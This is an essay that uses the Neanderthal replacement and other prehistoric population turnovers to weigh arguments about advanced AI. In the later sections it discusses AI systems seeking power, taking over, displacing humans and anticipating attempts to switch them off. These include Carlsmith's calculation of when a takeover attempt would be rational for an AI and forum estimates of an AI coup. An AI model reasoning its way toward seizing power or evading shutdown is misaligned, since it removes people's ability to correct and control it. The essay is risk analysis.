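2,000 × 1.01^345 ≈ 62,000

A population growing at 2 percent per generation reaches about 1.85 million. Compared with 1 percent growth, that is one extra person per 100 in the next generation, a difference no archaeologist could detect from scattered campsites. A real population would run out of land long before reaching that size, but by then the faster-growing group would occupy most of the land. In the simulations by Shultz and colleagues, a side that won 52 percent of the border contests was almost certain to win overall.

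A complete victory is therefore poor evidence of a large advantage. Reich told Patel that the history was "not a triumphal march of superiority and inferiority" and that which group prevailed in any one place was almost random, although African lineages spread across Eurasia over the long run. Premise 3 is plausible if it means a modest advantage in numbers or organisation, but the evidence does not establish even that. It gives little support to the idea that modern humans won because they had better minds.

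### The steppe migration and an older expansion

Replacements on a similar scale have happened between groups of modern humans. Farmers had lived in Britain for about 1,500 years when they put up the last large stones of Stonehenge, around 4,500 years ago. Reich said in 2024 that within a century about 90 percent of them were gone, replaced by migrants from the continent with a great deal of steppe ancestry. Some archaeologists think the change only looks abrupt because the farmers cremated their dead and the newcomers buried theirs. Reich answers with unpublished data from the Netherlands, where DNA from before and after the same group arrived shows very little continuity.

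The farmers were densely settled and should have outnumbered the herders, but plague may have removed that advantage. Geneticists find the plague bacterium in 5 to 10 percent of the people they sample from around 5,000 to 4,000 years ago. The method misses many cases, and in medieval London plague pits it detected only about a quarter of the victims. If it misses the same share of the older cases, 20 to 40 percent of people died with plague. Reich suspects that the disease came from steppe rodents and that the herders had some protection against it. He adds that an epidemic kills people with cultural knowledge at random, which is the kind of loss that keeps a group below the critical mass. This is still speculation. The herders died of plague too, and a detection rate from one medieval epidemic may not apply to a different strain 3,000 years earlier.

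The steppe ancestry reached Britain through successive groups rather than one conquering people. The Yamnaya herders stopped where the grassland ended. Reich thinks men of another culture, the Corded Ware, then took Yamnaya women into their communities, and these mixed groups carried the ancestry further west. He says the Yamnaya lost out in that encounter, even though their genes later spread across Europe.

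In Reich's 2026 proposal about Neanderthal origins, the makers of Levallois tools brought their technique to Europe, but the locals absorbed the toolmakers, who contributed only about 5 percent of Neanderthal ancestry. Reich told Patel that the two populations had been apart for only some 400,000 years, so their children would have been healthy and local genes could flow in freely. When the same toolmakers expanded within Africa, they met people they had been separated from for about 1.2 million years. Genetic incompatibilities probably increase with the square of the time apart, so there would have been nine times as many, and the toolmakers took in only about 20 percent local ancestry. On this account, the groups' ability to interbreed had more effect on whose genes survived than the quality of their tools.

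Reich himself calls this proposal probably wrong. Alternatively, natural selection may have favoured the modern human mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosomes that Neanderthals carried. According to Seddon (2026), in *Early Homo sapiens expanded into Europe 300,000 years ago*, Reich calculates that their advantage was well under half a percent, which would give only a 2 to 3 percent chance that both would take over. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Did Levallois tools make Neanderthals human?*, still considers selection the better explanation. He also points out that Denisovans made Levallois tools. The oldest layers of Denisova Cave in Siberia, between 250,000 and 200,000 years old, contain both Levallois cores and Denisovan DNA, yet Denisovans seem to have received less African ancestry than Neanderthals did. If Hawks is right, the technique could spread between human groups with even less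 interbreeding than Reich supposes, and both Neanderthals and Denisovans were able to learn it.

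## What the precedent shows about AI

### Brain size and model size

In 2024, Patel suggested to Reich that bigger AI models might become powerful the way bigger-brained humans had. Reich replied that the comparison "doesn't map on in a simple way". A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, whereas computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude in 40 years. He added that chimpanzees and humans are about equally good at some logic puzzles, and that humans may instead specialise in learning from others.

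The point about size could equally support Patel's side. If tripling the brain was enough to separate humans from chimpanzees, a far larger increase in computing power might do far more. But people's brains were already large by the time of the expansion 50,000 years ago, so although the growth of the brain may hold a lesson for AI, the out-of-Africa expansion adds nothing to it.

Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard, goes further in a 2025 interview, Patel's *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. He says that Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans, so the people who expanded may have been individually less able to process information. He suspects that they had institutions that kept distant groups in contact, and perhaps projectile weapons such as bows. He compares them to the Inuit, who spread from northern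 Alaska to Greenland with dog sleds, whaling boats, bows, and customs that connected scattered communities. The Inuit wiped out the Dorset, who had no bows. The Dorset had probably once had better technology, but as they spread out, their languages diverged, groups lost touch, and techniques disappeared. Henrich admits that nobody knows what the equivalent advantages were 50,000 years ago.

If Henrich is right, AI systems could resemble the expanding population without being any smarter than people. Patel made a similar argument to him. Developers can copy everything an AI system knows, the copies could exchange internal states instead of words, and there could be billions of them. People would be like the isolated Tasmanians by comparison. Henrich saw "great potential for expanding the collective brain", his term for the knowledge and problem-solving ability of a connected population. But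 many inventions start with copying mistakes or chance meetings. He mentioned a study of Silicon Valley in which companies cited each other's patents more often when their employees went to the same coffee shops. He worried that near-identical AIs would have too few accidents and outside shocks. Patel suggested running many different versions and keeping whichever worked best, and Henrich agreed that variety might fix part of the problem.

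The comparison with Tasmania also assumes that the AIs would not share their knowledge with people. Today's systems learn from human writing and people learn from them, so people and AIs could form one collective brain. Henrich is particularly interested in that possibility, in which AI would help groups of people who already have inventions in mind.

Whether AI would take off suddenly is a separate question. Patel told Greenberg that the cultural change behind the expansion resembles an "unhobbling", a seemingly minor change that makes a system much more powerful. He credits the term to Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. He also described Quintin Pope's counter-argument that people had capable brains for hundreds of thousands of years but kept losing what they learned, so they had large unused potential when they finally began to retain it. AI developers have never had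 this problem, because they can train each new model on the old data and add more. On this view, the human case gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI. Pope's argument is convincing for training data but weaker for what AI systems learn on the job, since a way to pool the experience of millions of working copies might release a lot of unused potential at once.

In the 2026 interview, Patel made another argument about AI based on human evolution. Selection over the last 10,000 years had acted more strongly on other traits, such as the immune system, than on intelligence, whereas developers train AI for intelligence alone. Reich agreed that there is "more room at the top" for intelligence, as there is for height and many other traits, but said that pushing one trait to an extreme would probably mean sacrificing others. This makes minds more capable than ours plausible, but it isn't evidence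 about what happens when one kind of mind meets another.

### A more capable kind of mind

The best-known argument about humans meeting more intelligent AIs is what *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) calls the "second species" argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.) It holds that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and that AIs will eventually be better at both. Ngo expects these AIs to pursue large, long-term goals, because many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour. By default, those goals will conflict with ours, because human wishes are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Humanity might then become only the second most powerful "species" on earth and lose control of its future.

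Ngo calls the argument plausible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will destroy humanity, is much more certain. In an article for Time, quoted in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He and Nate Soares made the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

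Ngo's reasoning would stand even if modern humans had never met another kind of human. History can help assess the step from greater ability to control, which critics dispute. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) lists three objections. First, elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them. Second, "cognitive ability" is too vague, since calculators outperform people at arithmetic without dominating them. Third, humans may owe their position more to the knowledge they store and share than to individual ability. The history of the expansion supports this third objection, but the objection offers little reassurance about AI, because AI systems can also store and share knowledge.

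Many versions of the argument involve a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The founders never had one. Most of the early groups that presumably shared their advantages died out, and although a slightly higher growth rate might have been enough to prevail in the long run, it doesn't give a group the power to dominate others. The expansion is a much better example of one population displacing another without a decisive strategic advantage than of a population having one.

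The distinction matters because, according to Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the classic case for AI risk leans heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over the world very easily. Carlsmith, a philosopher, asks when an attempt would be rational from the AI's own point of view. In simplified form, it would be if

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*

where *p* is the chance of success, *S* and *F* are the values the AI places on success and failure, and *B* is the value of its best peaceful alternative. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and the peaceful alternative 80. An attempt then makes sense only if the chance of success is above 80 percent. With a 99 percent chance, the AI would hold back only if peace were worth 99 or more. A nearly all-powerful AI would therefore have to be almost perfectly content to leave people in charge,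 whereas a weaker one might hold back for many reasons, including an aversion to lying or killing that its developers had trained into it.

Commenting on Carlsmith's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users worry about AI risk, Matthew Barnett argued that AIs would have little reason to attempt a violent takeover. He reasoned that war harms both sides, others would resist, the AIs would not be united, and an AI could get much of what it wanted through lawful work and trade. Erich Grunewald replied that similar considerations had applied to modern humans and Neanderthals. Violence harmed both sides then too, the Neanderthals had a strong motive to fight back, and modern humans had no common leadership and probably often fought one another. The Neanderthals still went extinct, in his view largely because of modern humans. He added that AIs might likewise compete with people for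 land and energy, and that their population might be larger and grow faster.

In reply, Barnett accepted that a less intelligent population *sometimes* dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one, but denied that this happens *by default* when their values differ. He also thought the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent was "rather weak".

He is right that a single case can't establish what happens by default. But his original argument was about whether AIs would choose to attempt a takeover, and the Neanderthals may have disappeared without anyone choosing to take over. In the models of their extinction, bands use resources, have children and move into vacated territory, and good reasons to avoid a war don't stop that process.

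Barnett did not find peaceful displacement very alarming in itself, since AIs might have as much moral worth as people. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, was more worried. He wrote that once AIs held most of the power, they might decide that humans used too many resources, reduce humans' rights by legal means, and leave a small human population in something like a nature reserve.

In an earlier thread, *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) asked readers to imagine Neanderthals brought back to life, genetically engineered to be smarter and stronger than us, and integrated into our society. He doubted that they would exterminate humanity, at least in the near to medium term, even if they became numerous enough to defeat everyone else. He argued that anyone who predicted extermination should describe specifically how and why it would happen, and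 he asked the same of predictions about AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that takeover and extinction are different. He put the chance of an AI coup at perhaps 25 percent but thought that humans would probably survive one.

Barnett's example partly assumes its conclusion, because his Neanderthals already live under the same laws as everyone else. His request is fair, but the real Neanderthals do little to help meet it. Nobody knows how the last of them died, so their history shows an outcome but no mechanism to look for in AI.

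### A small group of people

The founders are a poor model for an AI laboratory or political faction that seeks power. They were several bands with no plan, no central command and no knowledge of how things would turn out, and their descendants stayed few for many generations. A laboratory, by contrast, has a strategy, a chief executive and known competitors.

"Dominance" also means different things in the two cases. The founders were successful in that they had a great many descendants. That gave them no power over strangers, and by the time those descendants had spread across Eurasia, they had split into populations that knew nothing of one another. A faction would want to control people who are alive now, and to do so within its own lifetime, so a military coup is a much closer precedent.

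A more promising comparison is with what Patel calls an AI firm, a company whose employees are all AIs. He told Greenberg that human companies cannot reproduce what makes them good. Their best people leave, their culture decays, and most are gone within a few decades. An AI firm could copy its best team a thousand times and assign each copy a different problem. Copies of the chief executive could read every customer complaint and merge what they learned.

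Large firms would gain most from this. An extra $1 billion spent on training comes to $1,000 per copy for a company that runs a million copies of the resulting model, but $1 million per copy for one that runs only a thousand. Patel points out that specialist developers could cancel this advantage by selling one model to many small customers. He expects firms to get bigger but has no strong opinion on whether a single firm would dominate the rest, as he believes the "small tribe" did.

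The value of a lead depends on the speed of progress. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If some measure of ability doubles every year, the leader is about 19 percent ahead. If it doubles every week, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2¹³, or about 8,000. A decisive strategic advantage looks likely only in the second case. The expansion of modern humans gives no reason to expect growth that fast, and Pope's argument, if it is right, is a reason to doubt it.

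### Differences between the two cases

The replacement of the Neanderthals was too slow for anyone to see. Modern humans and Neanderthals overlapped in Europe for at least 5,000 years. People also take decades to pass on what they know. Henrich told Patel that hunters in foraging societies are fastest in their early twenties but most successful between 36 and 40, because there is so much to learn. A copied AI would have all of its predecessor's experience from the start. If the number of AIs doubled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in ten years, while a human population growing by 1 percent per generation would need about 20,000 years. A small advantage that took millennia to matter among hunter-gatherers could therefore matter among AIs within a few years.

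The supply of chips and electricity would limit such growth, however, and organising AI systems may take longer than copying them. Patel expects that making an AI firm efficient would take many years, just as people took thousands of years to learn to run large states and companies. People can also count AI systems and measure what they do, whereas no Neanderthal could have known that their kind was disappearing across a continent. But because the process would be faster, people may have much less time to react.

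Interbreeding left Neanderthal DNA in billions of living people, but humans and AIs cannot interbreed. On its face this makes the prospects for humans worse, because it rules out biological absorption. Some people hope for a different kind of merger, which could mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", in a passage that AI Impacts quotes. Barnett has also suggested that merging with AIs may be humanity's best long-run hope. He expects AIs to take on many human values as well, since they learn from human data.

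The Scientific American opinion article *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* predicts that humans and AI will merge at the level of organisations, such as companies with human owners and machine-run operations. But its own example shows that this might do little to protect people. Of two states run by AI, one pursues its citizens' pleasure and the other pursues resources and technology. The second grows stronger, may conquer the first, and might eventually dispense with its humans. Some Neanderthal DNA survives in modern humans, but that did not help the Neanderthals as a people, and the survival of human values would likewise be little comfort if humans themselves died out.

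People also design AI systems, choose their training, and can test them and switch them off, whereas Neanderthals did not make modern humans. If that control is real, it is the best reason to doubt the parallel. Bostrom argued in 2015, in another passage that AI Impacts quotes, that the Neanderthals had no "off switch" for humanity because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent AI would be much better at this. His argument applies to an AI that already has hostile aims and great ability. Developers can work on much weaker systems first, and Carlsmith thinks these could help with safety research, cybersecurity and the control of later models. He thinks it is an open empirical question whether training can shape an AI's motives well enough.

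Finally, the Neanderthals lived in small, isolated bands, while people today have governments, courts and treaties. In *What Makes Us Smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". A state could license AI developers, break up a dominant firm or cut the power to a data centre. Neanderthal bands had no comparable way to hold back their neighbours. Such institutions give people a good chance of stopping a laboratory that openly tries to seize power.

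Institutions are less obviously a defence against gradual displacement. If Henrich is right about the expansion, institutions were part of the winning side's advantage, and AIs that own property and work for companies would benefit from the same laws as everyone else. The Scientific American article recommends that people keep an economic role, because without one, competition would favour whoever spends least on people. Governments could require such a role, but each would be under pressure to relax the rule if its rivals did.
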